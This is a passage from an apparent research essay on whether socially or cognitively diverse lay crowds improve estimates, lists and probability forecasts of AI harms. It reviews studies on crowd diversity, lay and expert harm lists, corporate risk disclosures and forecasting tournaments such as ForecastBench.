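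Baars ran a smaller test with 162 people for a bachelor's thesis. Choosing people for variety in one demographic trait did not make their estimates significantly less correlated. Variety in personality may work better. Baars describes a 2011 experiment by Jain and colleagues in which pairs with different scores on a personality test gave more accurate combined predictions than pairs with similar scores.

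*Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser* (Barneron, Yaniv and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of Israeli twins, whose average ages were about 12 and 16. Participants guessed the number of sweets in nine jars. The researchers averaged the guesses in pairs and compared pairs of twins with pairs of unrelated participants from the same sample. In the samples of identical twins, who are about as alike as two people can be, unrelated pairs were more accurate than twin pairs by 0.11 standard deviations in both studies. In the samples of fraternal twins, who on average share half of their genetic variation, unrelated pairs had no reliable advantage.

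The gain for identical twins was small, and in the first study it was barely statistically significant. The result for fraternal twins is more useful to someone organising a crowd. They made about as good a pair as two people from different families, which suggests that differences in upbringing did little to make their errors differ. However, judging a jar of sweets depends little on life experience, and upbringing might matter more for a question about something only some people have lived through.

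The number of people matters too. Barneron and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which averaging one person's estimate with those of two others cut the error by about 30 percent, a much larger reduction than these studies found from mixing backgrounds.

All of these researchers collected estimates from people who could not see one another's answers. Mixed groups may have a further advantage when members can see each other's answers. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes a market experiment in which ethnically mixed groups of traders priced properties more accurately and had fewer bubbles than uniform groups, perhaps because members copied one another less.

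### What people expect from a mixed crowd

The survey results surprised the researchers, so they tested what other people would have predicted. In *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*, de Oliveira Chen and Nisbett asked participants to guess how different groups had answered three of the earlier questions:

- how conservatives and liberals had predicted candidates' vote shares in the Ohio primary
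- how Ohio State and Michigan fans had predicted the points in a football game
- how women and men had predicted the share of festival-goers who planned to attend a female folk show

The first two topics had 201 participants each, and the festival had 64. Participants also judged whether a mixed crowd or a uniform crowd would be more accurate, or whether both would be about equally accurate.

The correct answer was that mixed and unmixed crowds would do about equally well, but only 18 percent of participants chose it for politics, 17 percent for football and 10 percent for the festival. Most expected the mixed crowd to do better (58 percent for politics, 56 percent for football and 84 percent for the festival). They also thought that social identity predicted people's answers more strongly than it did. Football fans were less biased than participants imagined, although football looks like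 a good case for mixing because rival fans have reason to err in opposite directions.

The researchers then tested whether mixing would have helped if participants had been right about the groups. They treated the imagined answers as real and drew 1,000 mixed crowds and 1,000 uniform ones, with 36 members for politics and football and 16 for the festival. Even then, mixing made almost no difference to the political and football estimates. For Ted Cruz's vote share, the mixed crowds missed by 28.87 points on average and the uniform crowds by 28.85. Only the festival estimates improved much, with the average error falling by about a quarter, from 8.39 to 6.37.

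The imagined groups disagreed, but on politics and football they probably tended to err in the same direction. An organiser can't rule out this kind of shared error before the outcome is known.

### Mixing ways of thinking

Organisers can also vary how people reach their answers. Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, start from the theory that people judge in two ways. Intuition is fast and draws on whatever comes to mind, often from direct experience. Analysis is slow and weighs separate pieces of evidence. If the two methods produce different errors, averaging answers from both should cancel more error than averaging answers from either one.

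Keck and Tang randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told the first group to rely on intuition and, in the first experiment, gave them seven seconds per question. They told the second group to think carefully and ignore first impressions, with no time limit. The third group had no time limit and no advice on how to think. The tasks were to date 40 historical events, to estimate the probability of a win, draw or loss in 48 matches of the 2018 football World Cup, and to guess people's weight from photographs. The table shows the average errors of the largest crowds in each experiment.

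| Task | Analytical | Intuitive | No instructions | Half analytical, half intuitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates of events (years) | 87.7 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 52.3 |
| Football probabilities (percentage points from the betting odds) | 15.9 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 10.5 |
| Body weight (pounds) | 27.2 | 33.5 | 28.8 | 19.8 |

The half-and-half crowd did best every time, with errors about 27 to 36 percent smaller than those of the better single-method crowd. Its advantage grew with crowd size. Random assignment should have given the groups similar backgrounds, so the gain came from the instructions and time limits.

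The correlations between people's errors suggest why. A correlation of 1 means two people's errors rise and fall together from question to question, and zero means they are unrelated. On the football matches, the average correlation was 0.79 for pairs of analytical forecasters and 0.83 for pairs of intuitive ones, but only 0.41 for mixed pairs. On the historical dates, it was 0.18 for analytical pairs, 0.07 for intuitive pairs and −0.03 for mixed pairs.

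These results also fit the bracketing condition. If the analytical and intuitive groups had always erred on the same side of a person's true weight, the combined crowd would have missed by about 30 pounds, halfway between the two single-method crowds. It missed by 20, so the groups' averages must often have fallen on opposite sides. Adding the intuitive guesses helped even though individual intuitive guesses were about 8 pounds less accurate than analytical ones.

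The football experiment is the closest to harm forecasting, because participants gave probabilities. The half-and-half crowd had an average Brier score of 0.69, compared with 0.75 for each of the single-method crowds. Keck and Tang added up the squared errors for all three possible results, so their scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2. Mixing improved the forecasts, but they were still slightly worse than giving each result a one-in-three chance, which requires no knowledge of football and would have scored 0.67.

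Keck and Tang suggest that demographic differences often don't correspond to differences in thinking, which would explain why they succeeded where de Oliveira and Nisbett had not. They did not directly observe how participants reasoned, and they warn that adding intuitive answers could make the results worse on tasks such as formal logic, where intuition may be much less accurate. AI harms may pose a similar problem, because most people have spent a lifetime seeing other people's bodies but few have any experience of a welfare algorithm to base a quick judgement on.

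### Who expects what from AI

Background might matter more for judgments about AI than for predictions of football scores. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, cite earlier surveys in which men, younger people and those with more education or income tended to view AI more favourably. For their study, they asked people in the United States to write a short story about the future impact of personal chatbots, whether good or bad. They recruited 135 people and dropped 15 who had written about something else. Another 14 withdrew after the researchers questioned whether a language model had written their stories.

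Of the 106 remaining stories, 47 described benefits to individuals and 40 described harms to them. Only five described benefits to society, while 26 described harms to it. The writers worried more about the effects of relying on chatbots, such as lost jobs, weaker creativity and less human contact, than about chatbots malfunctioning.

The stories also differed by background:

| Comparison | First group | Second group |
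| --- | --- | --- |
| Described undesirable impacts: White writers and others | 59% | 44% |
| Described desirable impacts: White writers and others | 35% | 53% |
| Described desirable impacts: writers who had experienced discrimination at least sometimes, and others | 39% | 51% |

People of colour described more benefits for individuals than White writers did. This surprised the researchers, given the evidence that AI systems discriminate against people of colour. It also seems inconsistent with the finding that people who had experienced discrimination described fewer benefits.

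Only the first difference in the table was statistically significant, and it may be due to chance. The researchers ran 18 tests, checking nine characteristics against two outcomes, and at the usual threshold about one test in 20 comes out significant by chance. They call the analysis exploratory because the sample was small. The study therefore offers weak evidence for the first of de Oliveira and Nisbett's conditions, that identity predicts judgement. It can't test the third, because a story about the future of chatbots has no true value for the groups to bracket.

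Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, found larger differences. They surveyed 197 people, recruited to vary in ethnicity and age, about ten possible AI systems. Five would replace a human worker, such as a lawyer or a primary school teacher, and five would help with personal health, for example by planning meals. Each participant was asked about five of the systems, and said whether each should be developed and whether they would use it.

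The researchers counted a yes as 1 and a no as −1, so a difference of 0.1 on their scale equals 5 percentage points. These are some of the differences they found after adjusting for other demographic traits:

| Trait | Question | Difference | In percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women and others who were not men, compared with men | Should any of the systems be developed? | −0.29 | about −15 |
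| The same comparison | Should the job-replacing systems be developed? | −0.48 | −24 |
| Frequent experience of discrimination | Should the job-replacing systems be developed? | −0.36 | −18 |
| Asian participants, compared with White | Should the job-replacing systems be developed? | 0.40 | 20 |
| Strong liberals, compared with moderates | Would you use any of the systems? | −0.34 | −17 |

The gender gap for job-replacing systems is about half a standard deviation, which meets the condition that the difference be at least moderate. It is also one of the firmer results, whereas the gap for discrimination only just reached significance. Acceptance was also higher among people who often used generative AI and lower among those who knew more about AI ethics.

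Even so, participants' answers depended more on the system than on any of these traits. About 83 percent wanted an AI for computer support, but only 38 percent wanted an AI primary school teacher. Participants were divided on an AI that interviews people to decide whether they qualify for government support, with 58 percent in favour. Of the ten systems, this is the closest to Amsterdam's Smart Check. One supporter thought the AI might be less biased than a human interviewer.

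Answers like these mix forecasts with values. In 30 percent of their explanations about the AI teacher, participants appealed to a rule or principle, such as the idea that human interaction is simply better. Two people who expect the same consequences from an AI teacher could still disagree about whether anyone should build one. Such questions have no true value that could lie between the groups' answers, however far apart those answers are.

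In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed 2,197 people image search results, some of which earlier researchers had identified as biased against marginalised groups. Participants from marginalised gender or sexual orientation groups were more likely to rate the results as severely harmful, but those from marginalised racial groups did not show a similar pattern. Experiencing discrimination and having friends or relatives from marginalised groups also affected the ratings.

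Gender predicted people's views in both of the larger studies, but race did so inconsistently. White writers described more harms from chatbots, Asian participants were more willing to see AI replace workers, and race made no comparable difference to how people rated biased search results. An organiser who balances a crowd by ethnicity may therefore get less variety of opinion than expected. Asking people whether they have experienced discrimination, or how often they use AI, may be a better way to find people with different opinions.

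### From concern to accuracy

Groups can differ in concern without differing in accuracy. If women rate a fraud-scoring tool as more harmful than men do, they may think wrongful flags are more likely, or they may give the same probability as men but think a wrongful flag does more damage to the person flagged. They may also be thinking of their own chances of being wrongly flagged, which can differ from men's. Smart Check wrongly flagged women more often than men in its live pilot, so a woman who worried about it and a man who did not could both have judged their own risk correctly. None of the three AI studies can separate these explanations, because their participants did not estimate the probability of a defined harm.

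If people do forecast from their own risk, a mixed crowd could have an advantage, because the average forecast of the group that faces more harm would be above the overall rate and the other group's would be below it. But the difference in risk would have to be large. Smart Check wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. If a tool with the same disparity wrongly flagged 10 in every 100 men, it would wrongly flag about 12 in every 100 women. That 2-point gap would hardly matter if individual guesses varied as widely as those in the invented example.

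A mixed crowd would help more with a harm that falls almost entirely on one group, but only if the organiser combines the answers carefully. Suppose a system harms 40 percent of the people in a group that makes up 5 percent of the population, and harms nobody else, so the overall rate is 2 percent. If everyone correctly forecasts the rate for their own group, a crowd drawn half from that group and half from the rest of the population will give an average of 20 percent, ten times too high. Weighting the two groups by their share of the population would correct the average, but a separate forecast for each group would be more useful because it would also show who is likely to be harmed.

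## What lay crowds add to a list of possible harms

A harm can go on the list even if only one person in a hundred mentions it, whereas an average would barely reflect that person's answer. Researchers have asked lay people to name the harms of government algorithms, hiring tools, AI in the news and general-purpose AI, and where they measured this, the lists grew as more people contributed. It is less clear whether experts would have missed the added harms, or whether those harms later happened.

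### How a list grows

Suppose each person has a probability p of naming a particular harm, and people answer independently. The probability that at least one of n people names it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one person in ten would name a particular harm, a group of five has a 41 percent chance of listing it, and a group of 20 has an 88 percent chance.

The choice of people matters most when few people know about a harm. Suppose benefit claimants make up 2 percent of the population, and half of them would name a certain harm that nobody else would. Fifty people picked at random would have about a 40 percent chance of listing it, while five claimants would have a 97 percent chance. Recruiting by experience can therefore make a list much better, even though recruiting by background did little to improve the accuracy of everyday estimates.

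Larger groups are also more likely to suggest harms that could never happen. If one person in ten would name a particular impossible harm, a group of 20 will probably list it. Useful suggestions can also be lost when the list is sorted. For example, a reviewer who has never lived on benefits might remove a harm suggested by claimants because it sounds far-fetched.

### Five reviewers for each algorithm

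*Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) measured how lists of possible harms grow, using 745 algorithms from American government bodies. The algorithms came from Algorithm Tips, a database that helps journalists find stories. One helped set Medicare payments to doctors, and another showed fire risks within a community. For each algorithm, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, read a short description, rated how far they agreed that the algorithm could have negative impacts on society, and explained their rating.

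The researchers trained a classifier to discard explanations that gave no real reason. It removed about a third and left 2,560, so each algorithm had 3.43 usable reviews on average, and only 20 percent of algorithms had all five. They then ran a topic model, which groups texts with similar content, and merged its output by hand into 21 topics. To see what each extra reviewer added, they shuffled the order of the reviewers ten times and averaged the counts.

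| Reviewers | Average number of topics | Added by the last reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | – |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 0.9 |

Most of these 21 topics are not harms. Nine are areas of life, such as education, six are types of impact, such as efficiency, and three record only whether a reviewer was positive, negative or neutral about the algorithm. The other three are concerns about the algorithm itself (bias, privacy and harmful results), and each additional reviewer added only about 0.3 of these on average.

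One of the algorithms estimated the economic effects of climate change. The first reviewer contributed the topics "environment", "positive" and "financial costs", and the other four added bias, a neutral view, efficiency, privacy and decision-making. Perhaps three of these eight topics were harms.

Even a small increase can be useful. Another algorithm identified factories that might need an inspection, and its designers presumably had public safety in mind. Some reviewers pointed out that if it led to needless closures, workers could lose their jobs and health insurance, and their mental health could suffer.

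It is hard to say when a crowd runs out of ideas. In a small check on algorithms with more than five reviews, new topics had mostly stopped appearing by the fifth reviewer, except for types of impact. But a topic model detects recurring themes, so a harm named by only one worker would probably have been grouped under a broader topic. The method is therefore likely to miss unusual ideas, which are a large part of the reason for asking a crowd.

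Barnett and Diakopoulos also compared the crowd's topics with a list of ethical concerns that academics had compiled from earlier research. The crowd raised the problem of biased data and, less precisely, weak evidence and unfair outcomes. It missed three other concerns:

- Inscrutable evidence: people cannot tell how the algorithm reaches its results.
- Transformative effects: the algorithm changes society in lasting ways, for example through a default setting that shapes decisions for decades.
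- Traceability: it is unclear who is responsible when the algorithm does harm.

The task explains some of these gaps. A brief description gave the workers little chance to judge whether anyone could explain an algorithm's output, and nobody asked them who should answer for its mistakes. They also tended to think on a smaller scale than society as a whole.

The researchers concede that they may have measured "cognitive volume" rather than cognitive diversity. Five people write more than one, but one person given five times as long might also have covered more topics. The researchers did not test this or compare a mixed crowd with a uniform one, and no experts reviewed the same algorithms. Governments were already using these algorithms, so it was possible to look for the predicted impacts, but the researchers did not try.

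### Lay lists beside expert lists

*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a comparison with experts. It surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited evenly across five ethnic groups and two age groups. Participants imagined an AI similar to current chatbots and a far more capable one five to ten years away. They listed tasks each AI could do and picked the task they expected to change most. They then described how people could be harmed, both if someone misused the AI for that task and if the AI did it badly.

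| Harm | Share of answers about misuse | Share of answers about poor performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal financial loss | 16.3% | 20.7% |
| Physical harm | 12.9% | 23.7% |
| Manipulation | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Misinformation | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| Mental harm | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Loss of privacy or data security | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| Distrust of institutions | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| Distrust of AI | 5.1% | 5.8% |

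The researchers compared these answers with harms that experts had identified. The two sets overlapped, but participants raised new harms or described known ones in more detail, including distrust of AI, distrust of institutions such as the medical profession, and stalled progress. Participants seldom mentioned environmental harm or the labour that goes into AI's training data, both of which experts discussed. Mun and colleagues conclude that the two approaches complement each other.

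The comparison is loose, however, because the experts had considered AI systems in general, whereas each participant had one task in mind. Someone thinking about medical diagnosis has little reason to mention the electricity that AI uses. The smaller percentages are also rough, because GPT-4 coded three-quarters of the answers and its agreement with the human coders was only moderate to substantial.

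A harm needs only one mention to make the list, as long as whoever sorts the answers does not discard all the rare ones. When the researchers asked what good would come of not developing the AI, about two of the 295 participants mentioned the environment, and one of them explained that AI needs a lot of energy.

In the same part of the survey, participants described the harms of not developing an AI system, which technology assessments often leave out. A third described limits on human potential, such as time wasted on tedious work, while 17 percent saw no harm. The best predictor of whether participants wanted the AI developed was how serious they thought these harms were. A list of only what an AI system might do wrong would have omitted these harms.

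Before their chatbot study, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) used the same story-writing method in *Anticipating Impacts* to compare people in different roles. They asked residents of the European Union to write about how generative AI could harm the news in five years' time. They kept 119 of the 156 stories, removing those that were off topic or that a language model had probably written. The remaining stories came from 35 news consumers, 41 content creators, such as journalists and marketing writers, and 43 technology developers.

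All three groups described job losses, inaccurate news, misinformation and political polarisation. Other harms appeared only in some groups' stories:

| Harm | News consumers | Content creators | Technology developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental harm | Yes | No | No |
| Copyright infringement | Yes | No | No |
| Addiction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blurring of journalism and advertising | No | Yes | No |
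| Hacking | No | No | Yes |
| Loss of control over AI | No | No | Yes |

Developers have obvious reasons to think of hacking. But only consumers raised copyright, even though content creators stand to lose from infringement. An organiser who asked each group only about the harms it seemed likely to know about would have missed the copyright concern, which is an argument for asking every group about every kind of harm.

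Some of the differences come from the instructions. The researchers told each group to write about a main character in its own role, so consumers had more opportunity to describe private distress. Before writing, everyone also read about generative AI's limitations, including inaccuracy and bias, which may help explain why nearly every story described a decline in the quality of news. One story was enough for a "yes" in the table, and each group had only about 40 writers, so some gaps are probably due to chance. The writers also had a good deal in common, since 106 of the 119 were white and 84 had a university degree.

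Kieslich and colleagues wanted plausible stories, not predictions. The stories can therefore be used to add possible harms to a list, but not to judge which of them are likely.

### The work of sorting

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, tried to make the search for harms more systematic. For each AI system, they drew up a grid that paired the people and organisations it might affect with the ways it might go wrong. Their software turned each cell into an unfinished story. In one, the reader is a job applicant whom a hiring system has wrongly judged unqualified, and has to complete a sentence about how this could cause harm. Three crowd workers completed each story, and the language model GPT-3 completed it three times.

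The 98 workers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 answers about five systems. The researchers sorted the answers into more than 50 kinds of harm. This table shows how many different kinds came up, on average, for each affected person or group:

| System | Crowd workers | GPT-3 | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting toxic messages at work | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Moderating online posts | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
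| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Deciding on loans | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

Crowd workers and GPT-3 together named 22 to 36 percent more kinds of harm than the better of the two did alone. Some of that gain must come from having twice as many answers. The researchers did not test whether six crowd workers would have done as well as three workers plus GPT-3.

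GPT-3 gave more examples of poor service, lost opportunities and damage to well-being, while the workers gave more examples of legal trouble, damaged reputations and stereotyping. Language models have improved greatly since these experiments in 2022, so a crowd might add less to a current model's list.

The researchers flagged about 40 percent of the crowd's answers and had the work redone, because people had typed gibberish, copied irrelevant text from Wikipedia, finished in under five seconds or answered wrongly when asked the colour of the sky. Even after that, 7 percent of all the answers were not meaningful, and nearly two-thirds of those came from crowd workers.

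The true rate of false alarms could be far higher than 7 percent. An answer counted as meaningful if it made sense, described a harm and was relevant to the system, even if that harm would never happen.

Buçinca and colleagues then interviewed nine specialists in responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company. The specialists first tried to think of harms themselves and then looked through the lists. All nine found plausible harms they believed they would have missed. One specialist, reviewing the system that moderates online posts, realised they had forgotten the human moderators, whose job is already stressful.

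This study comes closest of these to testing what a crowd adds to an expert panel. But the specialists had only part of a 50-minute interview to think of harms on their own, and a panel with several days might have found more. The lists also mixed the workers' answers with GPT-3's, so it is unclear how many of the surprising harms came from people.

Some specialists feared that, with the tool, people would review harms instead of imagining them. At ten minutes per answer, one person would need about 17 working weeks to review all 4,113. Grouping similar answers saves time, but a heading such as "mental health" can hide the detail that made an answer useful. One specialist wanted the tool to rate the severity of each harm, and another asked whose values such ratings would reflect.

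In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) used a similar grid to trace harms back to their causes. They described biases that can enter an AI system as developers build and deploy it, such as training data that underrepresents part of the population. They then asked people and a language model which harms would follow if the system diagnosed diseases or helped with hiring. The answers varied with the bias and the setting.

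Developers may find such links easier to act on than a bare list of harms, because each link points to a decision they could change. But the links show only which harms people find plausible, not that a bias causes them.

Developers can also lengthen a list of possible harms without asking a crowd. *RiskLens* (2026) describes two tools that draw on past harms. BLIP collects undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles, and Farsight shows developers reports of incidents relevant to the application they are building. A crowd that only repeats the news would add little to these tools. To add more, it would have to contribute harms without a precedent or details that reporters had left out.

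### What specialists leave out

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, looked for gaps in specialists' lists by comparing them with recorded incidents. Their evidence on developers came from model cards, the descriptions that developers post with their AI models on the website Hugging Face. Of about 461,000 cards, only 14 percent had a section on risks, and in most of those the developers had left the template blank. The completed sections contained 37,401 mentions of risks.

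Researchers' views came from the MIT Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. The 869 incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports.

| Category | Share of developers' mentions | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
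| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance on AI and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44 percent) and about technical failures and limitations (37 percent). These two categories account for about half of the incidents, so the developers' main concerns were reasonable.

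Rao and colleagues describe malicious use and misinformation as blind spots of both groups. "Blind spot" seems too strong for the researchers, because the shares measure how much emphasis each harm gets. A framework that names fraud once among 50 risks has still identified it, even if fraud later accounts for many incidents. The incident figures also depend on what journalists choose to cover, and researchers may have good reason to write about slow social harms that rarely make the news.

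The gap between 4 percent and 22 percent for developers is harder to dismiss, but 96 percent of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so a few paragraphs about bias, copied many times, could have lowered the share of every other risk. The comparison also does not account for whether an incident happened before or after a developer wrote a card, so it does not test whether developers foresaw the harm.

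Vague entries are another problem. One developer warned that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces". That could refer to the kind of fraud in which scammers used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars, or to many other things. Such an entry is hardly more useful than no entry for preventing a particular harm.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) took dates into account. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, must publish the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents and the filings of 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 of the incidents, they had filings from both before and after the incident.

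| | Company had disclosed this type of risk beforehand | Company had not disclosed it beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosed in the next filing | 845 | 99 |
| Not disclosed in the next filing | 7 | 950 |

For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. When the researchers used seven broad types of risk instead of 24, the figure was still 42 percent. Companies had disclosed the relevant type for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of what the researchers call social system harms, such as damage to the supply of news or to democratic processes.

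In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of harm that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, a type of harm Alphabet had not disclosed.

Companies may foresee harms that they don't disclose, because they write these filings for investors and can leave out harms that cost them nothing. The table provides a rough way to tell whether they omitted a type of harm for this reason or because nobody there had thought of it. If nobody had thought of it, an incident involving the company's own system should have drawn attention to it. But of the 1,049 incidents whose type was missing from the company's earlier filings, only 99, or 9 percent, led the company to include that type in its next one. This suggests that most of the omissions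 reflect what companies choose or have to report, and that a broader list of possible harms would not change that.

### Whether lay people named the missed harms first

No study appears to show that lay people predicted harms that specialists had missed and that later occurred. Rao and colleagues note that their comparison lacks the views of end users and affected communities. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents only with what companies had written.

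Developers write little about malicious use, while lay people in the survey by Mun and colleagues often mentioned manipulation. These findings come from separate studies and are hard to compare, because the survey included a question specifically about misuse. Developers might have named as many such harms if asked the same question. Many of the survey participants may also have been recalling news stories about deepfakes and other misuse more than foreseeing new harms.

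In the summer of 2023, some of the writers told stories in which news organisations lost revenue to competition from generative AI. About a year later, the changes to Google's search algorithms threatened the revenue of the Turkish outlets, but for a different reason. These outlets lost readers who would have reached them through a search engine. Whether the writers foresaw this depends on how closely a forecast has to match the event. If the standard is loose enough, almost any pessimistic story about AI and the news would count as correct.

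Amsterdam's Participation Council warned of discrimination in advance, but the city's developers were already trying to prevent it, so the warning did not add a new harm to their list.

Before a new system launches, a fair test would give lay people and experts the same description of it, the same question and the same amount of time. Later, judges who did not know which group had written each item would compare both lists with what had happened. They would have to count false alarms as well as correct predictions, since a group could otherwise win by listing every harm it could think of.

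## How the public, experts and superforecasters compare on probabilities

A crowd that is good at listing possible harms may be bad at estimating how likely they are. Two large projects have scored the public's forecasts alongside those of superforecasters, and one also included experts, but few of their questions were about harm from AI. The public and experts have also answered survey questions specifically about AI harms, but most of those answers cannot be checked for years.

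### Individuals in a forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The institute also collected forecasts from educated members of the public. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups' scores.

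Experts who answered questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like the gap between the middle of a ranking and the bottom 3 percent.

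These scores compare individuals, but an organiser wants to know how accurate laypeople's combined forecasts would be. Among the tournament's participants, taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The institute's summary gives no score for the public's median. If the public's forecasts had improved as much, their median would still have been about 0.82 standard deviations less accurate than a typical participant. Matching the participants' median would have required an improvement of about 2.82 standard deviations.

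The public may well have gained more than the participants from combining answers, because combining helps most when answers vary widely, and people who know little about a topic often make very different guesses. But a gain nearly three times as large seems a lot to expect, and combining does not remove a shared bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* uses the public only as a baseline for the other two groups, so it is a poor guide to how well a lay crowd could forecast.

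Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or figures that change slowly. People who tend to expect dramatic changes would have scored badly on these questions, which may explain some of the public's poor result.

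AI progress was an exception because a lot happened. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
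| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If an event happens, a forecast of 2.3 percent gets a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. The experts' forecast of 8.6 percent gets 0.84, only a little better.

The experts' smaller errors on AI may not reflect better knowledge. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

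Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks, so we can't use the scores to decide whose forecasts of distant AI harms to trust.

### Medians on ForecastBench

The institute's other project, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to a test of crowds because the researchers scored each group's median forecast. They built it to measure how well AI models forecast compared with people. They recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website that finds survey participants. They also recruited 39 superforecasters. Both groups answered questions from the same set of 200, on subjects such as protests, inflation and share prices. Some questions came from public data series and the others from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

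These are the Brier scores for forecasts up to 180 days ahead:

| Forecast | Data questions | Market questions | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Best AI model tested in 2024 | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

Answering 50 percent every time would have given an error score of 0.25. The public's median cut that error by about half, and the superforecasters' median cut it by about three-fifths. The public clearly knew something, but the superforecasters were more accurate even though each question had only 8 answers from them and about 49 from the public.

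Some of the gap may come from the working conditions. Members of the public had an hour for 20 questions. The superforecasters had nine days, and about halfway through they could read one another's forecasts and discuss them. Nobody knows how well the public would have done with the same time and help. The superforecasters were also generalists, so the results don't show how a lay crowd compares with a panel of specialists.

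AI models have since overtaken the public's median, which ranked second in 2024 but had dropped to 22nd when Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger published *How well can large language models predict the future?* in autumn 2025. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That comparison relies on forecasts superforecasters made in 2024, which the researchers adjust for the difficulty of newer questions, so it becomes less reliable over time. The public's result also dates from 2024. Even so, an organiser who wants probabilities from a lay crowd now needs a reason to think the crowd will add something to an AI model's forecast.

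### Expectations of AI progress

People's views on harm depend partly on how capable they expect AI to become, and the public has expected slower progress than the other groups. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey the institute began in 2025, asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' results on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Several systems had already matched the superforecasters' results by July 2026, so all three dates may be too late.

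In spring 2026 the panel also forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when each group expected models to reach eight hours on this measure. The median forecasts were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

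The groups agreed more about the near future, expecting a figure of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours.

The public has also been slower to change its mind. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance, once in summer 2025 and again about nine months later. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.39 levels for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public.

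Some shorter-term forecasts of AI progress have been close to the actual results. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median survey forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best result was 40.7 percent. The largest miss was on Cybench, which tests hacking, the skill in the survey with the most obvious potential for harm. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low.

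### A major AI harm by 2050

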